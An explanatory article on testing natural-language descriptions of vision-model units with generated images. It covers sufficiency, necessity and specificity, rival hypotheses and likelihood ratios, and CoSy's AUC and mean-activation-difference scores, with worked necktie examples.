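# Testing what a vision unit tracks: sufficiency, necessity and specificity with synthetic images

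## Units, descriptions and generated test images

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input. Some sort photographs into categories, and others turn an image into a form that a language model can use. The network computes layers of intermediate numbers between input and output, and some of these rise and fall with things a person can name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a part of one network that detects table lamps and a part of another that detects bicycle wheels. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, try to describe each such part in a short text, such as "table lamps" or "responds to neckties".

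These descriptions can help repair a classifier. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) worked on a dog-breed classifier whose training images paired each breed with one kind of background, such as snow or jungle. Their system, MAIA, identified 22 of the 512 units in the last layer as responding to the dog regardless of background. A simple new classifier built on those 22 units alone reached 84 percent accuracy on test images that broke the pairing, compared with 73 percent for the original. The repair depends on accurate descriptions, because keeping a unit that is labelled "dog" but responds to snow would preserve the fault.

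An easy way to check a unit's label is to generate images of what the label describes and measure the unit's response. The choice of images affects how much this check can establish.

### From a part of the network to one number per image

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network, or combination of parts, that gives a single number for an input. A neuron is the simplest case. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the usual unit is a channel, meaning one filter together with its outputs at every position. Many papers also call a channel a "neuron", and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) states that it does so.

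A channel does not give one number straight away. It gives a grid of them, the activation map, with one value for each region of the image. To compare whole images, researchers pool the map, most often by taking its average. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a method for scoring descriptions, use

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\sum_{l=1}^{h}A_{kl}(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the activation map for image $x$, and $w$ and $h$ are its width and height. The result, $a(x)$, is the unit's activation for that image. Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch, so the same step is often necessary there. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, average over positions in two current image encoders, one of which has 4,096 positions per image.

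A unit's average activation depends on both how strongly it responds and how much of the picture the response covers. Suppose a channel has a 7 × 7 map and gives the value 10 wherever there is a necktie and 0 elsewhere. In a full-length portrait, the tie might cover two of the 49 cells, so the pooled activation is 20/49, or about 0.4. In a close-up, it might cover twenty cells, which gives about 4.1. The close-up scores ten times higher even though the channel responds equally strongly to each patch of tie. This effect can distort comparisons between generated close-ups and ordinary photographs.

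### Units that respond to more than one thing

Many units have no single nameable trigger. *Network Dissection* already acknowledged that one unit might detect several concepts, but its analysis kept only the best match for each unit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) shows a neuron that activates on both dog faces and cupcakes. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in several concepts.

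Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It takes the layer's vector of activations $v$, converts it into a usually longer vector $\phi(v)$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not:

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b.$$

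In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to minimise $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$. The first term is the squared error in reconstructing $v$. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\phi(v)$, weighted by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes these values closer to zero. Each entry of $\phi(v)$ is an SAE feature, which can be tested like any other unit, with one activation per image after pooling.

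SAE features tend to be more focused on one concept than the neurons they come from. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by how similar images are to one another, giving most weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. In one layer of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE with no more units than the layer scored 0.61. When people judged which of two sets of top-activating images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Since 0.61 is the score of the best feature rather than a typical one, a tester cannot assume that any given SAE feature stands for a single concept.

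Some units respond to one concept only when another is also present. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* opens with a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone, so the natural description, "grass", would be wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues thought such cases common enough to build artificial units of this kind for testing MAIA, including one that detects a dog only if a leash is also present.

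### Where descriptions come from

Most methods for describing a unit start from the images, or regions of images, that activate it most. Bau and colleagues took the top 0.5 percent of a unit's values over all positions in a labelled image collection and looked for the concept whose hand-marked outlines best overlapped those positions. This method can't identify a concept that nobody outlined. CLIP-Dissect works without outlines. It uses CLIP to rate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph, then picks the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations, with most of the weight on the strongest activations. Captioning methods don't need a fixed vocabulary. MILAN, the system in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, marks the active regions in a unit's top 15 images, and a captioning model trained on human annotations writes a phrase for what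 they share. More recent systems add a language model. The one in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses it to condense captions of the top images into several candidate descriptions, then generates images from each candidate and chooses between them using the unit's activations on those images. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) repeatedly have a language model propose a concept and an image generator draw it, using the unit's activation on the generated images to guide the next proposal. For about a quarter of the units they studied, the winning description came from the language model rather than the starting vocabulary.

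Suppose one of these methods has described a unit as "necktie", and the unit's top 15 images all show men in suits. The description fits all 15 images, but it would fit them equally well if the unit responded to shirt collars, jacket lapels, or the V-shape a jacket makes below the chin, because the photographs contain all of these.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT CSAIL, where MAIA was developed, describes a similar case with a real neuron. The neuron's top images show people in formal attire and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA produced three hypotheses about what the neuron responds to, namely facial expressions, chins and neckties, but the images alone were not enough to choose between these hypotheses.

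Fifteen images are also very few. MAIA draws its top images from the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 labelled photographs, so the description rests on 0.03 percent of them. Kopf and colleagues object that such images reflect only the extreme upper end of a unit's activations and may misrepresent its overall behaviour. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that an evaluation limited to the top images doesn't check whether the description fits images that activate the unit moderately, or whether all the images that fit the description activate it. A photograph of a rack of ties in a shop would help with the second check for the necktie unit, but the top 15 might well contain nothing like it.

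Ferrando and colleagues found errors of this sort. They obtained a second description of each SAE feature without using photographs, by adding the feature's direction to the encoder's internal state while it processed a blank white image and having a language model describe the result. For one feature, the usual description, based on its top images, was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The blank-image method produced a dense tangle of thin branches with small dark berries, and no bird. They then examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In one of the two encoders, 125 of the 300 had a top-image description that named an animal although the feature appeared to track the background. These were the worst disagreements, so the rate among all features must be much lower. The count fell to 19 when the describing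 model received images with everything outside the active regions blacked out, which suggests that the surrounding scene was misleading it.

A description drawn from top images is therefore a hypothesis. It may well be right, but testing it requires different images.

### Images made to order

Testing a hypothesis requires images chosen for the purpose, but for most descriptions no labelled set of photographs exists. A method that can return any phrase will return some, such as "grass near animals", that no dataset uses as a category. Kopf and colleagues therefore turned to generated images. A text-to-image model produces pictures from a written prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Within minutes, such a model can generate fifty pictures of almost anything a tester can describe.

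A tester also gains control over what else appears in the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues show MAIA generating a bow tie on a child and a bow tie on a pet, which helps separate the effect of the tie from that of the person who normally wears it. An image editor, which changes an existing picture according to a written instruction, gives tighter control. In one of MAIA's experiments, the editor added antelope horns to a horse, a combination that a photograph collection is unlikely to contain. For the formal-attire neuron, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rose. Because most of the picture stayed the same, this rise is much easier to attribute to the tie than a difference between two unrelated photographs would be.

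Image generation and editing are now standard tools in this field. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists both among its agent's tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives an agent that labels SAE features three main functions: fetching the top photographs, generating images from text, and editing images. Photographs remain useful. When Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either MAIA's top photographs or its image generator, its descriptions became less accurate on average. The photographs are a good source of hypotheses, and the generator can then supply the cases they lack.

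Every test with generated images has two limits. The generator may not draw what the prompt describes, as Zaigrajew and colleagues found with abstract phrases such as "weighted axis". The unit may also respond to the look of generated images as well as to their content. Kopf and colleagues measured slightly higher activations on generated images than on photographs of the same class, although the two ranges overlapped heavily.

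If we generate fifty pictures of neckties, the necktie unit's activation will probably rise, but it would also rise if the unit tracked shirt collars. A generated necktie usually comes with a collar, and often with a jacket and a man wearing both, much like the photographs that suggested the description. Before generating any images, it is therefore worth deciding which ones would show that the description is wrong.

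## Why a strong response to concept images does not identify what a unit tracks

The most direct way to check a description is to generate images from it and count how many activate the unit. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* for neurons near the end of image classifiers. Their measure, the activation rate, is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary photographs do. One neuron had two candidate descriptions, both based on the images that activated it most. "Small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98. They took this as confirming the coat description and as evidence against the beard description.

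About three quarters of the generated beards failed to activate the neuron strongly, which is good evidence that it does not track beards. The evidence that it tracks a curly dense coat is weaker. A generated picture of such a coat probably also shows the dog, so a neuron that responded to poodles might also score close to 0.98.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

"Responds to neckties" can mean that neckties activate the unit, that only neckties do, or both. To separate these readings, we can count the unit as active on an image when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, then sort images by whether they contain a necktie and whether the unit is active. The invented numbers below describe 10,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a necktie.

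| | Unit active | Unit not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No necktie | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Sufficiency is the claim that images containing the concept activate the unit. Its measure is the probability that the unit is active given that the concept is present:

$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{concept})=\frac{90}{90+10}=0.90.$$

Necessity is the claim that the unit does not activate strongly unless the concept is present. Its measure starts from the active images and gives the share that contain the concept:

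$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{active})=\frac{90}{90+198}\approx 0.31.$$

Nine neckties in ten activate this unit, yet fewer than a third of the images that activate it contain a necktie.

Specificity is the claim that the unit stays inactive on distractors, which are images that lack the concept but resemble it or show what usually accompanies it. Suppose that 250 of the 9,900 photographs without a tie show men in suits with open collars, and that the unit is active on 180 of them. Its specificity on these distractors is then 70/250, or 0.28, even though it is inactive on 99.8 percent of the other 9,650 photographs without a tie. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of all negative cases that test negative, but here it covers only images that a tester has chosen, so the figure means little without a description of them.

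Generated concept images all belong in the top row of the table, so making more of them gives no information about the 198 active images in the row below. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* illustrates the mistake with a fine for spitting on the street. Spitting is enough to get a person fined, but someone who did not spit may still be fined for jaywalking. Similarly, a unit that neckties activate may also be active when there is no necktie.

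### Equivalent in logic, different when measured

"Active only if there is a necktie" and "no necktie, no activity" are logically equivalent. Both are false if the unit is active on any image without a necktie, so the 198 photographs refute both. However, the share of active images that contain a necktie is 0.31, while the share of images without a necktie on which the unit is inactive is 0.98 (9,702/9,900). The same 198 failures lower both figures, but the first is a share of 288 active images and the second is a share of 9,900 images without a necktie, which are far more common than images with one. A researcher could cite either number as evidence that the unit needs neckties, but 0.98 would make the claim look much better supported.

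A single exception refutes a strict definition. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only those born within the sound of the Bow Bells. Hardly any unit will fit its description that exactly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies an "all and only" test to language models, and even that test yields error rates.

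These rates also depend on the threshold. Suppose a unit's activation is about 10 on images of neckties and about 4 on images of suits without a tie. At a threshold of 3, the unit counts as active on the suits, so the necessity figure is low. At a threshold of 6 it doesn't, and the figure is nearly perfect. Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to know what a small activation means needs the one from the lower threshold.

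The names "precision" and "recall" are also ambiguous, because published work assigns them in two opposite ways. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so precision is P(active | concept) and recall is P(concept | active). Other researchers treat the unit as a classifier that detects the concept, so precision is P(concept | active) and recall is P(active | concept). In the table above, 0.90 is the precision under one convention and the recall under the other. It is safer to write out the conditional probability.

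An example from the same paper shows why a tester needs both numbers. A unit activates on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | P(active given concept) | P(concept given active) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 |

A test of sufficiency alone gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same perfect score. A test of necessity alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

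### Removing the concept from a single image

Necessity across a collection differs from causal necessity within one image. To test whether the necktie causes the activity in a particular picture, a tester removes the tie, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the activation again. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of methods for explaining neural networks, classifies such changes to the input as a way to study the causal link between a concept and a neuron.

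Either kind of necessity can hold without the other. A unit might respond to both neckties and cupcakes. Removing the tie from a portrait of a man deactivates this unit, so the tie was causally necessary in that picture. But pictures of cupcakes without ties also activate the unit, so a tie is not necessary across the collection. Another unit might respond to a tie or a jacket lapel, in a collection where every visible lapel comes with a tie. Every active image then contains a tie, so P(concept | active) is 1. Yet removing the tie from a portrait may change the unit's response little, because the lapel keeps it active.

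Changing the unit itself instead tests how the rest of the model uses the unit's activity. Ji and colleagues studied a neuron whose strongest response in a picture of a cat fell on the eyes. When they switched the neuron off, the classifier lost accuracy mainly on cats and their relatives. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the neuron to recognise cats, but it does not show whether the neuron needs eyes to respond or would also respond to other parts of a cat.

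Biologists have argued over the same terms. They commonly call a gene or a group of neurons necessary for a behaviour if disabling it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that these two findings are not related in the way that "necessary" and "sufficient" are in formal logic. They propose "indispensable and inducing" instead, and would prefer researchers to state the limits of each experiment.

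Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two different experiments and don't intend it to define anything. A gene can be sufficient but not necessary because another gene does the same job, or necessary but not sufficient because several genes must act together. Similarly, neckties are sufficient but not necessary to activate the vision unit that also responds to cupcakes, and grass is necessary but not sufficient to activate a unit that responds only to grass near animals.

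For unit descriptions, the Yoshiharas' worry is somewhat justified even if Anderson and Sternberg are right about genetics. People use a label such as "necktie" much like a definition, to predict which images will activate the unit and which will not. Evidence that comes only from images with neckties doesn't support the prediction that images without them will fail to activate the unit.

Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that sufficiency always depends on circumstances. Neuroscientists may call a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs working lungs and vocal cords. Likewise, a necktie may activate a unit only at certain sizes, at certain angles or on certain people. A careful report of a positive result would therefore claim only that the pictures this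 generator produces for "a necktie" activate this unit.

### Rival explanations for the same result

Suppose fifty generated pictures of neckties all activate the unit strongly. The unit may track neckties, but at least six other hypotheses could also explain this result. The table gives an image that would test each one.

| What the unit may really track | Sufficiency of "necktie" | Necessity of "necktie" | Specificity of "necktie" |
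|---|---|---|---|
| A broader concept: formal dress | Holds for ties worn as formal dress | Fails: an evening gown | Fails: a suit with an open collar |
| A narrower concept that the generator happens to draw: dark silk ties | Fails: a yellow knitted tie | Holds | Holds |
| A companion: a man's face | Fails: a tie on a hanger | Fails: a swimmer's portrait | Fails: a man with an open collar |
| A part or texture: stripes | Fails: a plain tie | Fails: a zebra | Fails: a striped scarf |
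| One of several triggers: neckties or cupcakes | Holds | Fails: a cupcake | Holds, unless a distractor contains a cupcake |
| The look of generated pictures | Fails: a photograph of a tie | Fails: a generated bowl of fruit | Fails on generated distractors, but seems to hold on photographs |

The narrower concept is the only rival here that violates sufficiency alone. Distractors can't reveal it, because a unit that tracks dark silk ties doesn't respond to anything that is not a tie. Revealing it requires a wider range of neckties, which a generator may not produce unless prompted. *DIMCIM* (2025), which presents a method for measuring variety in text-to-image models, reports that one model drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt named no colour, although it could draw them in other colours when asked. If the prompt "a necktie" produces mostly dark silk ties, the description will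 pass its test even though the unit doesn't respond to many real neckties.

Parts and textures are difficult to rule out because a picture of the whole object usually includes them. Ji and colleagues report a neuron that other methods tended to label as an object, "brush", while their own method produced "bristles of various colors". Generated brushes have bristles, so they should activate the neuron whichever label is right. *AnyBottle* instructs its labelling agent to find out whether colour, texture or a single part drives the response before settling on a description. The agent can recolour an image, blur the texture while keeping the outline, or crop the image to the suspected part. It must also explicitly rule out any attribute that the unit does not need. For the necktie unit, an agent might report that stripes and colour make no difference, which is more useful than a label that doesn't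 mention them.

Specificity can't replace necessity, because a unit can have several unrelated triggers. A sensible tester would choose scarves, open collars and bow ties as distractors for "necktie", but would be unlikely to include cupcakes. If the unit also responds to cupcakes, it could be inactive on every distractor and still be active on thousands of images without a tie. Distractors test necessity where it seems most likely to fail, so they can miss triggers unrelated to the concept.

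The look of generated pictures probably explains little of a unit's response in most cases, because Kopf and colleagues found only a small difference between generated images and photographs of the same class. It still matters when the effect is weak. A tester who compares generated neckties with photographs of other things can't tell whether the unit is responding to the tie or to the look of the picture.

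Oikarinen and colleagues classify most failed descriptions as too specific or too generic. "Necktie" is too specific for a unit that also responds to cupcakes, because it covers only some of what activates the unit. It is too generic for a unit that responds only to ties worn with a suit. If a unit instead responds to something that often appears with neckties, such as a man's face, "necktie" is wrong in both ways, because it leaves out faces without ties and includes ties without faces.

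### How much one image can distinguish

An image helps to choose between two hypotheses only if they lead us to expect different responses to it. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. For an image that activates the unit, it is

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{unit tracks neckties})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{unit tracks suited men})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the unit does not respond, the ratio uses the probabilities of no response instead. All the probabilities below are invented.

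| Test image | P(active) if the unit tracks neckties | P(active) if it tracks suited men | Ratio if active | Ratio if quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a suit and tie | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Necktie on a hanger | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Man in a suit with an open collar | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 9.5 |

Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the image of a man in a tie activates the unit, the probability of the "necktie" hypothesis rises from 50 to 51 percent. If the image of a tie on a hanger activates it, the probability rises to 95 percent. If the hanging tie does not activate the unit, the probability falls to 5 percent, so this image can also provide strong evidence against the hypothesis.

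More pictures of men in ties add little evidence. If all fifty activate the unit, and each counts as independent evidence, the combined ratio is (0.95/0.90)⁵⁰, or about 15, which is less than the 19 from a single picture of a hanging tie. On these figures, even a true necktie unit would usually miss two or three of the fifty, and each miss halves the odds. If the unit responds to 47 pictures and does not respond to three, the combined ratio is only 1.6. These ratios may also overstate the evidence, because fifty pictures from one prompt may not be independent and may share much the same pose, clothing and lighting.

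The image of the man with an open collar can be evidence for "necktie" even though it contains no necktie. If the unit does not respond to it, the odds shift towards "necktie" by a factor of 9.5. The psychologist Peter Wason found that people often overlook tests of this kind and instead try cases they expect to fit their rule.

A ratio of 19 applies only to the two hypotheses being compared. If the tie on the hanger is striped, a unit for stripes would respond to it too, and the ratio between "necktie" and "stripes" would be close to 1. A plain tie on a hanger would separate "necktie" from both stripes and suited men, but not from "hanging strip of cloth", so the experimenter has to list the rival hypotheses before choosing the images.

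### Companion cues in real descriptions

Real description methods sometimes name a companion, something that often appears with what the unit tracks, instead of what it tracks. Ferrando and colleagues found descriptions, based on a feature's top images, that named an animal although the feature appeared to track the background. They had a language model sort the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other", and this error was about equally common in their two image encoders.

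| What the describing model received | Gemma 3 encoder | InternVL3 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top images with active regions highlighted | 125 of 300 | 125 of 300 |
| Top images with inactive regions blacked out | 23 of 300 | 19 of 300 |

Ferrando and colleagues also combined this method with their blank-image one by adding the feature's direction while the encoder processed the highlighted top images. This barely reduced the errors, to 116 in one encoder and 117 in the other.

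The 125 errors out of 300 do not give an estimate of how often such errors occur, because Ferrando and colleagues chose these 300 features for disagreement between the two methods. The Gemma 3 encoder had 7,690 features in use. If the sorting was right, at least 1.6 percent of those were labeled with an animal's name when they tracked a background, and the rate among the features outside the selection is unknown. The count also assumes that the blank-image description is correct. Manual inspection often supported this, but nobody confirmed it for every feature.

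Testing with generated images would not necessarily have revealed these errors. Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each description and calculated how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. In the Gemma 3 encoder, descriptions based on highlighted images averaged 0.79 and those based on blacked-out images averaged 0.72. Yet the descriptions from highlighted images had far more animal errors among the 300 features, and across all features they overlapped slightly less with the active regions. In the InternVL3 encoder the two scores were almost equal, at 0.775 and 0.768.

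Part of the gap may arise simply because blacking out most of an image also removes information that helps a model describe the rest. But a description with a companion error can easily score high on this test. A picture generated from "bird on a branch" contains a branch, so a feature that tracks branches will respond to it. The comparison images were random photographs, and few of those would show a branch without a bird, so wrongly naming the bird would barely lower the description's score.

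## Scoring concept images against random photographs with AUC and mean activation difference

A unit's activation on a picture of a necktie is hard to interpret on its own. A value of 6 could be the unit's maximum or its typical response to almost any picture. A test therefore needs comparison images and a rule for turning the two sets of activations into a score.

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) provides both. Kopf and colleagues published it in 2024 as the first general method for scoring free-text descriptions of vision units, and many later tests with generated images use it or a variant.

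### The CoSy procedure

CoSy starts from a unit and a description and has three steps.

1. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, generates 50 pictures from the description. The default prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
2. The vision model processes these pictures and a set of control photographs, and the tester records the unit's pooled activation on each. The controls are normally the validation set that belongs to the model's training data. For ImageNet this means 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes.
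3. Two scores, AUC and mean activation difference (MAD), compare the two sets of activations.

To choose a prompt, Kopf and colleagues generated pictures of 50 ImageNet classes with five prompts and two generators, then used CLIP to measure how closely the pictures resembled photographs of the same class. With Stable Diffusion XL, the average similarity was 0.72 for the close-up prompt, 0.70 or 0.71 for three others, and 0.64 for "a painting of". Apart from the painting prompt, the wording made little difference. For Places365, a collection of scene photographs, a plain "photo of" worked best.

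The close-up prompt may make the test easier to pass, because average pooling favours a tie that fills the frame.

### Calculating AUC

AUC is the probability that a random concept image activates the unit more than a random control image. To calculate it, the tester compares every concept image with every control and counts the pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]}{|A_0|\cdot|A_1|}.$$

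Here $A_0$ is the set of control activations, $A_1$ is the set of concept activations, and $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ equals 1 when $a$ is smaller than $b$ and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of pairs.

Suppose the necktie unit gives 4, 6, 8 and 10 on four generated neckties, and 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 on five control photographs.

| Activation on concept image | Controls with a lower activation |
|---|---|
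| 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 | 5 of 5 |

The concept image has the higher activation in 19 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. A full test with 50 generated images and the ImageNet validation set has 2.5 million pairs. An AUC of 0.5 means that concept images rank no higher than controls overall, and a lower value means that they tend to rank lower.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", which refers to another way to get the same number. For any threshold, a tester can find the share of controls and the share of concept images that exceed it. Plotting the concept share against the control share for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues use is the height of this curve at a single point, where 1 percent of ordinary photographs exceed the threshold. AUC covers all thresholds, so the tester doesn't have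 to choose one.

Oikarinen and colleagues call this score "inverse AUC". Their "AUC" uses the description as the prediction and measures how well the presence of the concept separates active images from inactive ones. The two scores can differ on the same data, and readers cannot tell from the name "AUC" alone which one a paper reports.

AUC can also be tested for significance, because it is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares two groups. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, used this test to check whether a label matched a unit only by chance. For one unit, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels from their method all had p-values below 0.005.

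In the necktie example, there are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine activations belong to the concept images. Only two give an AUC of 0.95 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/126, or 0.016. With 50 concept images and 50,000 controls, any AUC above about 0.58 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a poor description can easily reach that.

### Calculating the mean activation difference

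MAD measures how far the average concept image lies above the average control. CoSy divides the difference by the standard deviation of the controls:

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_0},\qquad s_0=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a\in A_0}(a-\bar a)^2},$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean concept activation, $\bar a$ is the mean control activation and $n$ is the number of controls.

In the necktie example, the concept images average 7 and the controls average 2. The squared deviations of the controls are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 16. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2. MAD is therefore (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5, so the average activation for necktie pictures is 2.5 standard deviations above the average for the control photographs.

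### Order and size

AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If the strongest necktie picture produced an activation of 100 instead of 10, AUC would stay at 0.95, but MAD would rise from 2.5 to 13.75. A few extreme pictures can therefore produce a high MAD, while a high AUC requires most of the pictures to rank above most of the controls.

AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once every concept image activates the unit more strongly than every control. If the weakest necktie picture had an activation of 6 instead of 4, AUC would be 1 and MAD would be 2.75. Multiplying all four concept activations by ten would then leave AUC at 1 and raise MAD to 36.5.

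This saturation happens in practice. Kopf and colleagues tested output units, which sit in a classifier's last layer and each stand for one class, by generating pictures of six classes with ten random seeds each. The average AUC ranged from 0.992 for "beer bottle" to 1.000 for "hard disc". With scores this high, AUC can hardly distinguish a good description from a better one.

MAD reflects the size of the response, but it also depends on how widely the controls vary. If the highest control activation in the example were 25 instead of 5, the controls would have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 10.7. MAD would fall from 2.5 to 0.09, although the unit's response to neckties had not changed. AUC would fall only to 0.80. One photograph has this much influence only because there are five controls. In a set of 50,000, one photograph can change AUC by at most 0.00002, but a group of strongly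 activating photographs can still noticeably change MAD.

### Units that are zero on almost every photograph

SAE features are exactly zero on most images, which causes trouble for both scores.

Suppose a sparse unit has an activation of 0 on 49,900 of 50,000 control photographs and 1 on the other 100. The control mean is then 0.002 and the standard deviation about 0.045. Whenever a generated picture activates the unit, the activation is 5. The table shows the scores for three descriptions of this unit.

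| Generated pictures that activate the unit | AUC, ties count as losses | AUC, ties count as half | MAD | Difference without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 89 | 4.0 |
| 2 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.002 |

Kopf and colleagues' printed formula counts a pair only if the concept image has the strictly higher activation, so a tie counts as a loss. A description unrelated to the unit then scores close to 0, and 0.5 is no longer the chance level. Oikarinen and colleagues give half credit for a tie, which restores 0.5 as the chance level.

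Both conventions are in use. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies CoSy's scores to units of language models, using generated text instead of images, and gives the strict formula. Most statistical software gives ties half credit, so a paper's code may not match its printed formula. For a sparse unit, the two conventions can produce AUCs that differ by as much as 0.5.

MAD can exaggerate a weak response. In the second row of the table, only two pictures in fifty activate the unit, yet MAD is 4.4, a good score for an ordinary neuron, because dividing by 0.045 magnifies a mean activation of only 0.2. The denominator also depends on a few photographs. If 4 controls activated the unit instead of 100, MAD in the top row would rise from 89 to about 447 with no change in the unit's response to neckties. If none did, the denominator would be zero and MAD would be undefined. For such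 a unit, it helps to report the share of generated pictures that activate it at all, since it is easy to interpret and does not depend on either convention.

### Other ways to measure the size of a response

Several papers measure the size of the difference without dividing by the spread of the controls. Oikarinen and colleagues define MAD as the difference between the two means, which is 5 in the necktie example instead of 2.5. This avoids dividing by a very small spread, but a unit with activations in the hundreds will dominate any average over units.

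*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) divides the mean activation on generated pictures by the unit's highest activation on a set of photographs. If the necktie unit's highest activation were 20, its score would be 7/20, or 0.35. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rescales the mean so that the worst label in a list gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best label therefore scores 1 even if every label on the list is wrong.

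Ferrando and colleagues report an AUC along with the mean activation on generated pictures, which they don't compare with a control. Zaigrajew and colleagues also use the mean without a control to guide their search for descriptions, partly because AUC often saturates.

For a single unit with fixed controls, all these measures rank competing descriptions in the same order, because they only subtract a constant from the plain mean or divide it by a positive constant. The choice of measure matters when researchers average over many units or compare units.

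### True labels against random labels

A score is useful only if correct descriptions get high values and incorrect ones get low values. Hidden units have no known correct description, so Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units, which are each trained to respond to a known class. They took 50 output units from each of four ImageNet models and scored each unit once with its true class name and once with a randomly chosen one.

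The ImageNet controls include 50 photographs of every class, so photographs of the correct concept counted as negatives. Kopf and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the unit's own class removed from the controls.

| Model | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | AUC, random label, class removed | MAD, true label | MAD, true label, class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 6.46 | 6.59 |
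| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 7.11 | 7.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 7.74 | 8.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 13.12 | 14.7 |

Random labels had MAD scores between −0.19 and 0.13 in both versions, so both scores separated true labels from random ones almost perfectly. Removing the class left the AUC of the true labels unchanged to two decimals. The class's 50 photographs are only 0.1 percent of the controls, so they can't lower AUC by more than 0.001.

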